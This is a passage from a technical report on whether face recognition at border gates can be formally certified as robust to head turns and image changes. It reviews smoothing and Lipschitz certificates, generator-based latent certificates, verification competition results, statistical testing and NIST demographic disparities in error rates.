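Both of these methods require someone to choose the changes in advance. A more recent method takes them from the data instead. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use no generator and no list of attributes. For each photograph, their method works as follows:

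1. It finds the 500 photographs in a collection whose pixels are most similar.
2. It computes the main directions in which these neighbours differ from one another, and their variance λ in each direction.
3. It adds random noise to the original photograph along these directions, with standard deviation σ√λ. Directions in which the neighbours vary more receive more noise.
4. It runs the classifier on the noisy copies and counts the votes. If the lower limit on the winner's share, p_A, is above 50%, it computes r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

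This is the earlier formula with p_B set to 1 − p_A, the largest share the runner-up could have. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ in each direction. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a radius of 0.7 covers changes of up to 7 in the first direction or 0.7 in the second.

In their main face experiment, Niazi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, not to identify people, and tested it on 100 photographs. They compared their method with ordinary smoothing, which adds equal noise to every pixel value. At the same σ, ordinary noise is more than six times as strong as theirs, so they also tested equal noise of matching strength, first in all directions and then only in the directions of the neighbours. The table shows the percentage of photographs that were both classified correctly and certified.

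| σ | Ordinary noise | Matching strength, all directions | Matching strength, neighbours' directions | Noise shaped by the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2.0 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, the new method's advantage over ordinary smoothing is 46 percentage points, but most of it comes from using weaker noise. Against noise of matching strength, the advantage is 11 points. At σ = 1, the advantage is 39 points, most of which comes from using the neighbours' directions and only 4 points from varying the noise strength between them. Under strong ordinary noise, the classifier predicts "no smile" for almost any photograph and is right whenever the person is not smiling, so the 45% in the first column does not indicate stability.

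Niazi and colleagues also tested a network that labels each pixel of a portrait as skin, hair, eyes and so on. At σ = 0.5, they certified correct labels for 84% of pixels, compared with 27% for ordinary smoothing. In another experiment, they trained smile classifiers on people without a certain attribute and tested them on people with it. Glasses were among the attributes that lowered the certified share the most.

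These percentages include certificates of any size, and the certified regions are small compared with the differences between real photographs. At σ = 1, the average radius was about 1.16. In the same units, the neighbours vary by one standard deviation in each of about 500 directions, so a typical neighbour is about √500, or 22, away from the original photograph. The certificate would cover only about the first 5% of a straight line from the original to such a neighbour. More random samples would increase the radius, but even 10,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of only 3.2.

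The region is also extremely thin. The photographs have 150,528 pixel values, and the certificate covers changes in at most 500 directions. A new photograph of the same person will almost certainly differ in other directions, if only because of camera noise, so it will fall outside the region.

The guarantee also requires the noise to keep the shape computed for the original photograph. If the software looks up neighbours again for a second photograph, it will use differently shaped noise, and its answer may change even if that photograph lies inside the certified region. A border gate could avoid this by storing the noise shape with the passport photograph and using it for every comparison with that passport.

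The choice of neighbours is a more basic problem for face recognition. The 500 most similar photographs in a large collection mostly show other people, so the directions between them include differences in identity. This is harmless in smile detection, where the answer should not depend on who is in the picture, but a recognition model should change its answer when one person's face turns into another's. The method would need many photographs of the same traveller in different poses and with different expressions, which a border agency with a single passport photograph does not have.

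## Can the guarantee cover a comparison of two people the model has never seen?

The certificates for ArcFace and FaceNet are based on votes for names on a fixed list of enrolled people. A border gate has no such list, and its network usually was not trained on photographs of the traveller or the person in the passport. Researchers call this the open-set setting. The gate's decision depends on the angle between two embeddings, so a certificate has to bound how far a change to the photograph can turn an embedding. Several methods now do this, but only for small changes to pixel values.

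### Why class scores do not help

An ordinary classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. If the scores cannot change too fast, the winner's lead gives a certified radius. Brau and colleagues state this as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes.

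At a border gate, the model has no class scores to compare, because the layer that produced a score for each person in the training set has been removed. The gate instead checks whether the similarity between two face images reaches a threshold, so it may reject a traveller who resembles nobody else.

The threshold is set using comparisons of different people. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on removing private information from face embeddings, uses the standard method. For a false match rate of 0.1% on a collection with about 15.6 million different-person comparisons, it ranks their scores and takes the 15,639th highest as the threshold. Since operators may change their thresholds, a guaranteed limit on the angle is more useful than a yes-or-no certificate for one threshold.

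### Limiting how fast an embedding can turn

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, published what they describe as the first certificate for open-set face recognition. It requires an embedding network g with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all pictures x and x′.

Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. This condition was already known to be sufficient for classifiers, but angles required a new proof. Paik and colleagues also found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding. The software normally discards this length when it computes a cosine.

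A simple case shows why the length matters. Suppose the traveller's embedding has length m, and a change of size e, smaller than m, alters the photograph. The new embedding lies somewhere in a ball of radius e around the old one. Seen from the origin, the direction furthest from the old embedding is the one that just touches the edge of this ball. The line of sight meets the ball's radius there at a right angle, which gives a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse m and opposite side e. The embedding can therefore turn by at most

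arcsin(e / m).

Let g now stand for the gap, in degrees, between the pair's current angle and the angle at which the gate's answer flips. As long as the embedding turns by less than g, the answer stays the same. For gaps of up to 90 degrees, this gives the radius

R = m · sin(g).

For example, a threshold of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of 70 degrees. If the traveller's photograph and the passport photograph have a similarity of 0.5, their embeddings are 60 degrees apart, so the gap is 10 degrees. With m = 1, the radius is sin(10°), or 0.174. Doubling the embedding's length would double the radius, consistent with the proportionality Paik and colleagues found. The formula also works for an impostor whose angle is 10 degrees above the threshold angle. If an attacker could alter the passport photograph as well, the possible turns of the two embeddings would have to add up to less than 10 degrees.

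For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is m · sin(g) / L. Multiplying every embedding by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies both the embedding's length m and L by ten. Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a guaranteed upper limit, which Brau and colleagues describe as usually far too pessimistic. With 20 layers of constant 1.5, the limit is above 3,300, and an embedding of length 20 with a gap of 10 degrees would have a certified radius of about 0.001. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by building every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

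Paik and colleagues found that typical face recognition training allows only very small changes to be certified, even with the right kind of network. This is probably because the training rewards only the angles between embeddings, so it does nothing to make the embeddings long. They propose a different training method that allows much larger changes to be certified, and they tested it on a proof-of-concept implementation.

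*LipSim* (2023) trains a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate the embeddings of an existing image-similarity model, then fine-tunes it on human judgements of which pictures look alike. Engineers could try the same with ArcFace as the model to imitate. *LipNeXt* scales a 1-Lipschitz design to between one and two billion parameters, so network size is no longer the main obstacle.

### Smoothing an existing network

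Agencies that want to keep their present network can average its output over random noise instead. Ordinary randomised smoothing takes a vote between classes, but an embedding network doesn't output classes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with a search for a typical output. The method adds noise to the input many times, computes the outputs and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. The centre of this ball is the new output.

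Suppose a ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half the outputs after any permitted change. The smallest ball containing at least half of the altered input's outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share at least one output, because their shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%. Each centre is at most R from that shared output, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

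Finding the exact smallest ball can take too much computation. Kumar and Goldstein therefore centre the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R. For a change as large as the standard deviation of the noise, their settings require a ball that contains about 87% of the noisy outputs. If 87% of a traveller's noisy embeddings were within 5 degrees of the centre, the change could turn the smoothed embedding by at most 15 degrees, apart from a 1% chance of error and a small allowance for sampling. This example measures distance as an angle. Cosine distance gives a weaker limit because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

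The face experiment in *Center Smoothing* is about locating faces rather than identifying them. On celebrity photographs, the method certified the box that a face detector draws around a face. For changes of size 0.1 to 0.5, the median guarantee was that the new box would overlap the old one by at least 80%. Researchers have also extended certification to voices, for example in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* by Korzh, Karimov and colleagues.

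Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, simply average the embeddings, after scaling each to length 1. They measure how well the network copes with noise by a score S, which is

S = ½ (1 + average cosine between the noisy embeddings and the original one).

After any change of size e, the cosine between the averaged embedding and the original one is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − e/σ) − 1,

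where σ and Φ have the same meaning as in the earlier smoothing formulas. The bound requires Φ⁻¹(S) to be larger than e/σ.

Suppose S = 0.9, which means an average cosine of 0.8, and the change is half as large as σ. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is about 0.78, so the cosine is at least 0.57. That still allows a turn of 56 degrees, far too much for the traveller with a gap of 10 degrees.

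Xia and colleagues also extend the bound to comparisons with a second, fixed embedding, such as one from a passport. In the worst case, the angle by which the traveller's embedding moves adds to its original angle from the passport embedding. If the original similarity is 0.8, or 37 degrees, a move of 56 degrees brings the total to 93 degrees and lowers the guaranteed similarity to −0.04, which is below any sensible threshold.

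A gate could get a stronger guarantee from the same mathematics by averaging the similarity to the passport directly, because this avoids assuming that the embedding turns in the worst possible direction. Suppose noise lowers that similarity from 0.8 to an average of 0.64. The corresponding score is 0.82, and the formula guarantees an average similarity of at least 0.32 after the same change.

The experiments used three general image networks, not face recognition models. Xia and colleagues made the networks more tolerant of noise by adding one module that cleans the picture before it enters the network and another that corrects the embedding afterwards. They tested 2,500 photographs of objects and animals, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5. A photograph counts as certified if the cosine provably stays above 0.5.

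| Network | Average radius, no added modules | Average radius, both modules | Certified for changes of 0.5, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

The networks withstood much larger changes in practice. Under the stronger of two attacks, with changes of size 2, SigLIP 2 kept the cosine above 0.5 for 97% of photographs.

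Fewer answers can also be certified when the alternatives resemble one another. For changes of 0.25, SigLIP 2's answers were correct and certified for 85.6% of photographs when it chose among 50 kinds of object, but for only 10.5% when it had to find the right caption among thousands. Less noise raised the second figure to 29.2%. Xia and colleagues explain that many captions are similar, so the best one scores only slightly higher than the next. The same would probably happen in a search among millions of faces.

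The problem can also be turned back into classification, because "match" and "no match" are the two possible answers whoever is in the photographs. The software can then compare the two pictures many times, adding noise to both each time, and take a majority vote of the results. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short codes that online platforms use to recognise altered copies of known images. Its method also makes an invisible change to each reference image before publication, which moves the image further from the decision boundary. The certified radius was about 0.3 for all eight hashes tested. The same majority vote would work for faces, but it would still take thousands of runs per traveller.

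### Why these radii do not cover a turning head

All these radii limit the total change in pixel values, and a turning head changes a great many pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose a turn changes them by 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by exactly 0.1, the size of the change is

0.1 × √12,288 ≈ 11.1.

For the same average, any less even distribution makes the size of the change larger. If a tenth of the values change by the full 1 and the others stay the same, the average is still 0.1 but the size is 35. With a gap of 10 degrees, a 1-Lipschitz network would need embeddings of length 64 to certify even the smaller, evenly spread change.

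A radius of 0.5, by contrast, allows each value to change by only 0.0045 if the change is spread evenly, which is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. At 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a third of a step. Sun and colleagues therefore say their certificate does not cover arbitrary geometric changes or changes in colour and lighting, which they test instead of certifying.

Better networks and tighter proofs would enlarge the radii, but a certificate would still cover every picture within its radius, including pictures of other people. Suppose a traveller's photograph is 20 away from one of the same traveller with a turned head, and 15 away from one of a stranger in the original pose and lighting. A certificate with a radius of 20, enough to cover the turned head, would then guarantee that the gate also admits the stranger. A model that tells the two people apart cannot have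 such a certificate, however stable it is when heads turn.

### Checking a whole head turn against the threshold

A latent segment avoids this problem because it contains only the pictures along the turn. The Lipschitz condition can then cover the short distances between neighbouring pictures, much as TSS covers the angles between sampled rotations.

The software would generate pictures at regular steps along the segment and compute each one's angle to the passport photograph. Every other point on the segment is at most half a step from one of these pictures. If the generator has a Lipschitz constant K and the recognition network is 1-Lipschitz, the whole turn is safe if the gate accepts every sampled picture and

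K · (step / 2) < m · sin(g)

at each of them. For a segment of length 2, a generator with K = 50, embeddings of length 1 and gaps of at least 10 degrees, 288 pictures would be enough. The proof would need only one pass through each network per picture.

If the gate rejects the traveller for part of the turn, the gap shrinks to zero where the gate's decision changes, and a short stretch around that point stays undecided. The decided stretches give lower and upper bounds on the tolerated fraction, as in branch and bound.

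The main difficulty is finding a good value for K. If the safe limit for the generator were a million instead of 50, the same proof would take almost six million pictures. For a piecewise-linear generator, ExactLine could help by dividing the segment into pieces on which the picture changes at a constant, known rate.

An exact check is also possible if both networks are piecewise linear, even without the Lipschitz condition. Cosine similarity is not piecewise linear, but it comes in only at the last step. On each straight piece, the embedding is v(α) = a + α(b − a), where a and b are its values at the two ends. Let r be the passport embedding, scaled to length 1, and t a positive threshold. The gate opens where r · v(α) is positive and

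(r · v(α))² > t² ‖v(α)‖².

Both sides are quadratic in α, so the gate can switch between accepting and rejecting at most twice on each piece, and the quadratic formula gives the exact points where it switches. With r = (1, 0), t = 0.8 and a piece from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the condition becomes 1 > 0.64(1 + α²). This holds for α below 0.75, so the gate accepts the first three quarters of the piece.

The accepted embeddings form a convex cone around r, so if both ends of a piece are inside it, the whole piece is. But a piece with both ends outside the cone can still pass through it. For example, the gate rejects both ends of the piece from (1, 1) to (1, −1) but accepts the middle, (1, 0). GenProve's boxes could work too, with interval arithmetic giving a lower bound on r · v and an upper bound on ‖v‖. The amount of computation would depend on the number of pieces, which could be enormous for the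 large networks that border agencies use.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate that limits the angle between face embeddings over a whole latent segment and compares it with a deployed threshold. Pérez and colleagues certified real face recognition models against changes in latent space, but their method counts votes for enrolled names. Kumar and Goldstein also smoothed a generator's latent input, and guaranteed a limit on how much small moves of up to 0.05 would change the generated picture, as measured by a general image network. Measuring the change by this angle instead would give an open-set guarantee in latent space, although for an averaged model and, at these radii, probably for only a small part of a head turn.

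## Does a proof about generated faces apply to real photographs?

A certificate for a latent segment proves that the model's answer is stable on every image the generator makes along the segment. Applying it to real photographs requires assuming that those images include every view a camera would record as this traveller turned their head, and no others. The proof cannot establish this, because neither network contains any measurements of the traveller's head.

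### What the generator has to get right

The assumption has four parts:

- The starting latent vector reproduces the traveller's photograph. Otherwise the proof is about a slightly different face.
- The generated face remains the same person's along the whole segment.
- Only the named attribute changes. If the generator adds a smile as the head turns, the segment contains no unsmiling turned heads.
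- The segment covers the whole range that the certificate claims, such as every angle from 0 to 30 degrees.

A certificate is unsafe if the segment misses a real view of the traveller, because the gate may reject the traveller at an angle the certificate appears to cover. An extra face usually causes a false alarm. If the segment includes a stranger's face, a good model changes its answer there, so the proof fails even though the gate would have recognised the real traveller at every angle.

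Yuan and colleagues call finding the starting latent vector "straightforward and well-studied", and point to types of generator that can run in both directions. Their face experiments use generative adversarial networks, which do not come with an encoder, so someone has to train one or search for the vector, as the attack in *StyleAT* does.

A certified radius could cover a small error in this step. If the generated face is 0.3 away from the photograph, and the model's answer provably stays the same within 0.5 of the generated face, the proof applies to the photograph too. But an error of 1% in every value of a 64-by-64 colour image adds up to a distance of 1.1, and most current radii for large networks are smaller.

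### Does GCert's proof close the gap?

Yuan and colleagues argue that their latent segments are both sound and complete, meaning that a segment contains every changed image and nothing else. The argument depends on a condition they call continuity:

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′)

Here d is the distance between two latent vectors, D is the difference in what their images show, and C is a constant. The left side requires different latent vectors to give clearly different images, and the right side prevents sudden jumps in the image as the latent vector changes. The argument is that if a segment missed a changed image, two different latent vectors would produce the same image, which the left side rules out.

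But GCert itself relies on latent directions that do not change the image, for example to close the eyes without altering the background. Two latent vectors that differ only along such a direction produce the same image, so the left side fails for every value of C.

The paper's appendix tries to derive the left side from a lower bound on the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the image responds to small latent steps. The norm measures only the direction with the strongest effect. Consider a generator with two latent numbers and two pixels:

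G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0)

Suppose a generator maps the input (a, b) to the picture (a, 0). Its Jacobian is [1, 0 ; 0, 0], which has norm 1 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) give the same picture. A valid proof would need a lower bound on how much the picture changes in the direction that affects it least, but GCert's method assumes that many directions have no effect at all.

Even if the condition held, soundness would not follow. When the generator adds a smile as the head turns, each latent vector on the segment gives a different image and the images change without jumps, but none of them shows the turned head without a smile. The argument for completeness has the same weakness, because a bound on jumps does not stop a smile from growing gradually.

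Yuan and colleagues also rely on the directions being at right angles, so that moving along one does not move the face along another. But GCert computes the directions at the starting face, and they may have other effects farther from it. Suppose an eye pixel has the value z₁ and a background pixel has the value z₁². At z₁ = 0, the background's rate of change is zero, so the direction appears to affect only the eye. A step of 0.1 changes the eye by 0.1 and the background by 0.01, but a step of 1 changes both by 1.

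### What survives

The best reply is that the certificate does not need this argument. Yuan and colleagues define a changed image as whatever the generator produces when the latent vector moves along the chosen direction, so the segment contains exactly the changed images, whether or not the continuity condition holds. A sound certification tool then gives a valid proof about the model's answers on those images. The failed argument would have linked these images to real changes.

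A certificate also follows only one direction, so it doesn't matter if other directions have no effect on the image. But the image should keep changing along the chosen direction, because a generator that stops changing it partway can inflate the tolerated fraction. Suppose a gate accepts a traveller whose head is turned up to 20 degrees, and the segment is supposed to reach 40. If the generator turns the head evenly, the tolerated fraction is 50%. If the head reaches 20 degrees halfway along and then stops, the fraction is 100%.

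For a piecewise-linear generator, software could detect such stalls exactly. The picture changes at a constant rate between two bends, so the software only needs to check that the rate is above zero on every piece. This check would not rule out a head that turns to 20 degrees and then back again. Ruling that out would require measuring the angle itself.

### What the checks on generated images can show

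Yuan and colleagues tested their segments on rotation, shift, scaling and shearing. For each, they took 100 pairs of images that differed by a known amount and sampled 100 points on the segment between each pair. An intermediate image passed if it differed from the ends by no more than the ends differed from each other. All the intermediate images passed, for rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10 pixels and changes in size of up to 50%.

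This is good evidence against overshooting, such as a picture rotated by 90 degrees on a segment that should stop at 30. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because a segment that stayed at 0 degrees for most of its length and then turned rapidly to 30 would also pass. The 10,000 checks are not independent, because they come from 100 segments. Even if the sampling caught every faulty segment, 100 successes would be compatible at 95% confidence with up to 3% of segments being faulty.

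Yuan and colleagues also estimated the constant C from 10,000 inputs for each of four image collections, and got values from 2 to 5. With C = 5, the change in the image can be from a fifth of the latent distance to five times that distance. A generator may therefore turn the head 25 times as fast in one part of the latent space as in another and still meet the condition. The true constant may also be larger than the largest value in a sample.

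Random sampling is especially bad at finding directions that don't change the image. Suppose 35 out of 512 independent directions affect the image. Two random latent vectors will typically differ along those 35 by about 26% of their total distance, so their images will differ. To find two vectors that produce the same image, a tester would have to move deliberately along one of the other 477 directions.

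### Changes the generator has never seen

Yuan and colleagues discuss an attacker who defeats a face recognition model by opening the eyes in a picture, when the generator was trained only on faces with closed eyes. They consider this outside the scope of GCert and every other certification tool, because these tools certify stability only under the changes they check. Users can add images showing the missing change to the generator's training data, and the team has found that a few dozen are enough.

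This answer works if the certificate describes precisely which changes it covers. A certificate for "adding glasses" is too vague if the generator can draw thin frames but not thick ones. A border agency would reasonably assume that the certificate covered both, and the generator's users may not know that it can't draw thick frames.

A broader argument for using generators is that a failed proof can produce a counterexample image, as it does with the method for smooth generators in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Someone can then look at the image to see whether the problem is in the model or the generator.

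Counterexamples show faces that should not be on the segment, but testers need real photographs to find faces that are missing from it, such as faces with thick-framed glasses. Testers could photograph volunteers at several angles, find each photograph's latent vector, and measure that vector's distance from the certified segment. The distance may also vary between demographic groups if the generator draws some groups less accurately than others.

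### The steps before the network

At a border gate, a detector first finds the face in the camera's picture. Other software then locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate, scale and crop the picture before it reaches the recognition network. The GCert certificates apply only after these steps, when the face is already in position.

Turning the head also affects these steps. At 40 degrees, the eyes appear about 23% closer together than from the front. Software that scales every face to a fixed distance between the eyes would enlarge this one by 31%, and might cut off the chin. Using more points reduces the problem, but a certificate for the network alone does not cover the remaining error. If the detector fails to find the face, the gate rejects the traveller even if the network's tolerated fraction is 100%.

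*Center Smoothing* typically guarantees that a face detector's old and new boxes overlap by at least 80%. This is a start, but if overlap means the shared area divided by the combined area, the box could still slide sideways by 11% of its width. A certificate for the whole gate would have to show that the recognition network tolerates every crop this guarantee allows, in combination with the turn.

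The camera adds noise, blur and compression, and the lighting changes as the traveller moves. A latent segment has no width, so a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. Certifying a narrow region around the segment would help, but it would take more computation.

### How large a system can the tools handle?

The tools available in 2023 could certify face images of 64 by 64 pixels but not 256 by 256. ArcFace takes images of 112 by 112 pixels, which have about three times as many pixels as the certified ones.

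The limit depended on the strength of the guarantee. For driving scenes of 256 by 128 pixels, Yuan and colleagues used a faster method that is sound but not complete. They applied it to 500 images to prove that a self-driving car's network would keep its steering decision as rain or fog was added. The proof succeeded for 97.5% of images with light rain and 61.7% with heavy fog. The remaining images may include some where the decision would hold but the method could not prove it.

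More recent evidence comes from an annual competition in which research teams submit certification tools. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report the results. No set of questions in either year was about face recognition, but three sets join an image generator to a second network, as GCert does.

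| What the generator draws | What the second network does | Questions | Most answered, 2025 | Most answered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car at a stated distance | Estimates the distance | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| A sheared handwritten digit | Names the digit | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| The view from a taxiing aircraft | Steers the aircraft | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The car images are the closest to the face experiments. They measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Five inputs vary at once. One is the stated distance, and the other four control the surroundings. Since a head turn needs only one varying input, today's tools could probably certify larger face networks than those of 2023. But the competition varies its inputs only within small ranges, and a full turn would have to be split into many of them.

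These questions also test the generator. The tools must prove that the second network's estimate stays within a set error of the distance the generator was told to draw. In both years, the estimate fell outside that limit on 12 of the 21 questions. This shows that a generator's label and its picture can disagree even over a small range, at least as judged by a network trained alongside the generator. It is not a general failure rate, because the people who set the questions chose how much error to allow.

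The same idea could strengthen certificates for faces. An angle estimator trained on real photographs with measured head angles could replace the distance estimator. A tool could then prove that the estimated angle rises steadily from 0 to 30 degrees along the segment, which would rule out stalls and reversals and give the certificate a range in degrees. The guarantee would still depend on the angle estimator being accurate on generated faces.

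The aircraft questions come closer to physical units, because two of the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and its heading. Another set of questions avoids generators by using dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, from which software computes the view for any camera position. In 2026, the best tools answered 99 of 100 questions about these views, proving 93 and refuting six. But the camera moved by only about 0.01 millimetres or turned by 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering a 30-degree turn would take 60,000 such intervals.

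The competition includes a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel pictures. The best tool of 2026 proved for 66 of 72 pictures that small pixel changes could not hide the object. Certifying a full face detector against a turning head would be a much larger task.

### Can the certification tools be wrong?

The competition also shows how often tools make mistakes. In 2025, one tool reported that it had proved 190 out of 200 stability properties of image classifiers. When the organisers allowed for small rounding errors, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those results.

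In 2026, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it, and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted range. Ladner and colleagues explain that if the range were widened even slightly, one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the property over the wider range.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track and gave one incorrect result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 and gave no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Other tools gave dozens or hundreds of incorrect results, in one case largely because of a bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples.

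An agency can easily check a counterexample, but it has to trust the tool when the answer is "proved". Running two independent tools would reduce this risk. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Counting failures on real photographs

A regulator could avoid the generator by testing the whole gate on real people and calculating a statistical limit on its failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives such a limit. If a gate fails on a share p̂ of n independent trials, then with confidence 1 − α its true failure rate p satisfies

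p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

If the measured failure rate among 10,000 travellers is 0.5%, the true rate is at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of the network, and the result also covers the camera, the detector and the cropping.

When failures are rare, though, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials than an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows how many failure-free trials would establish each limit at 95% confidence.

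| Limit to establish | Exact calculation | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (EU limit for false non-matches) | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.05% (EU setting for false matches) | 5,990 | 6 million |
| 0.0001% (NIST setting for false matches) | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for quantities that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a head turn that the gate accepts. Suppose 1,000 volunteers turn their heads in front of the gate, and it accepts them for 95% of the turn on average. Then the average for the whole population is at least 91%, with 95% confidence. This gives a tolerated fraction for real faces, which testers can express in degrees if they record the angles.

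The trials must be independent and representative. A thousand photographs of ten people provide much less information than one photograph of each of a thousand people, and volunteers in a laboratory may behave differently from tired passengers. Because the limit is an average, the gate could still reject the same few travellers every time. If the agency changes the camera or updates the network, it needs new trials.

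The limit does not hold against attackers, who can choose their inputs. A certificate does, but only for images that the generator can draw.

Testers can also use each method to check the other. If the gate gets a generated face wrong, they know which pose to photograph. If the gate rejects a real photograph of a traveller at an angle that a valid certificate is supposed to cover, either the certified segment lacked that view or a step outside the certified network failed.

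## Do face recognition models cope with pose and image changes equally well for all groups?

Trials on real people can also show whether a gate works worse for some groups of travellers than for others. NIST's tests find very large differences between groups in false matches and much smaller ones in false non-matches. But NIST measures false matches on frontal portraits, so those results don't show whether a turned head or a blurred picture reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Few studies have measured this. In one of the most direct, an experiment with synthetic faces, false non-matches rose most for women and for Black and Asian people as the pose or resolution got worse.

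### How unequal are false matches?

*FRTE Demographics* describes NIST's continuing test of one-to-one comparison, with results last updated in March 2025. The test divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth. To measure false matches, it compares different people from the same group. This is realistic for a passport gate, since a thief would probably choose the passport of someone who looks similar. NIST gives each algorithm a single threshold, at which about 1 in 33,000 comparisons is a false match overall.

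False match rates can differ widely between demographic groups, even at the same threshold. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 match in 1 of 16,000 comparisons, two Kenyan women aged 20 or under in 1 of 200, and two Nigerian women over 65 in 1 of 72. The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. It is also how often a Nigerian woman over 65 would be accepted if she tried the passports of random Nigerian women her age.

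This algorithm came from Innovatrics in March 2023, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's face tests. High accuracy does not guarantee small gaps between groups. The talk also shows the false match rates of a very accurate December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company Cloudwalk, the highest of which is about 1 in 150. Biometric Update reported that both companies still had submissions among the most accurate in March 2026.

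NIST tests searches separately, with a collection of about 350,000 people from eight groups: men and women from eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the collection return somebody else. In one example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or about 40%. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. But one algorithm keeps every group within three times the rate for eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

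These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the collection. It contains more than three times as many East Asian as eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has more chances to resemble a stranger, which explains part of the 200-fold gap. It contains fewer West African than eastern European women, and with equal numbers the 19-fold gap for West African women would be about 50-fold.

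NIST first measured these differences on a large scale in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. For some photographs it knew only the person's country of birth, so it covered 24 countries with little recent long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race. False match rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between countries and were higher for women, children and the elderly.

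An independent test found smaller gaps and a partly different order of groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested one system on FairFace, a collection of real photographs. The false match rate was 2.5 times the median group's for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.2 times for East Asian faces and 0.3 times for White faces. Black faces were at the median, whereas NIST usually finds high rates for both East Asian and African faces. Women had 2.5 times the rate of men, and people aged 50 and over had 2.6 times the average. The ratio between the highest and lowest group was 8.7, but it depends on how researchers clean the data and rose to 15.7 with a different cut-off for discarding likely duplicates.

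### Missed matches differ less

NIST measures inequality between groups by dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. If three groups have rates of 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the geometric mean is 10 in a million and the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. In the July 2022 tests, nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but from about 6 to over 300 for false matches, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. An algorithm from Corsight scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches.

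The smaller gap, in false rejections, may still affect more travellers, because nearly everyone at a border gate carries their own passport, and a gap in false matches has an effect only when someone uses another person's passport. If a gate rejects 0.4% of genuine travellers in one group and 0.2% in another, the first group has 200 extra rejections for every 100,000 crossings.

Which group a model recognises less accurately can also depend on what has changed in the face. Grother reports miss rates for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched for matches among 1.6 million people, using photographs taken at least ten years after enrolment. Among people enrolled as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males, but at other ages males were easier to recognise. An average over all ages would hide this reversal, and an average over all head angles could hide a similar one.

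### Does a turned head or a poor image widen the gap?

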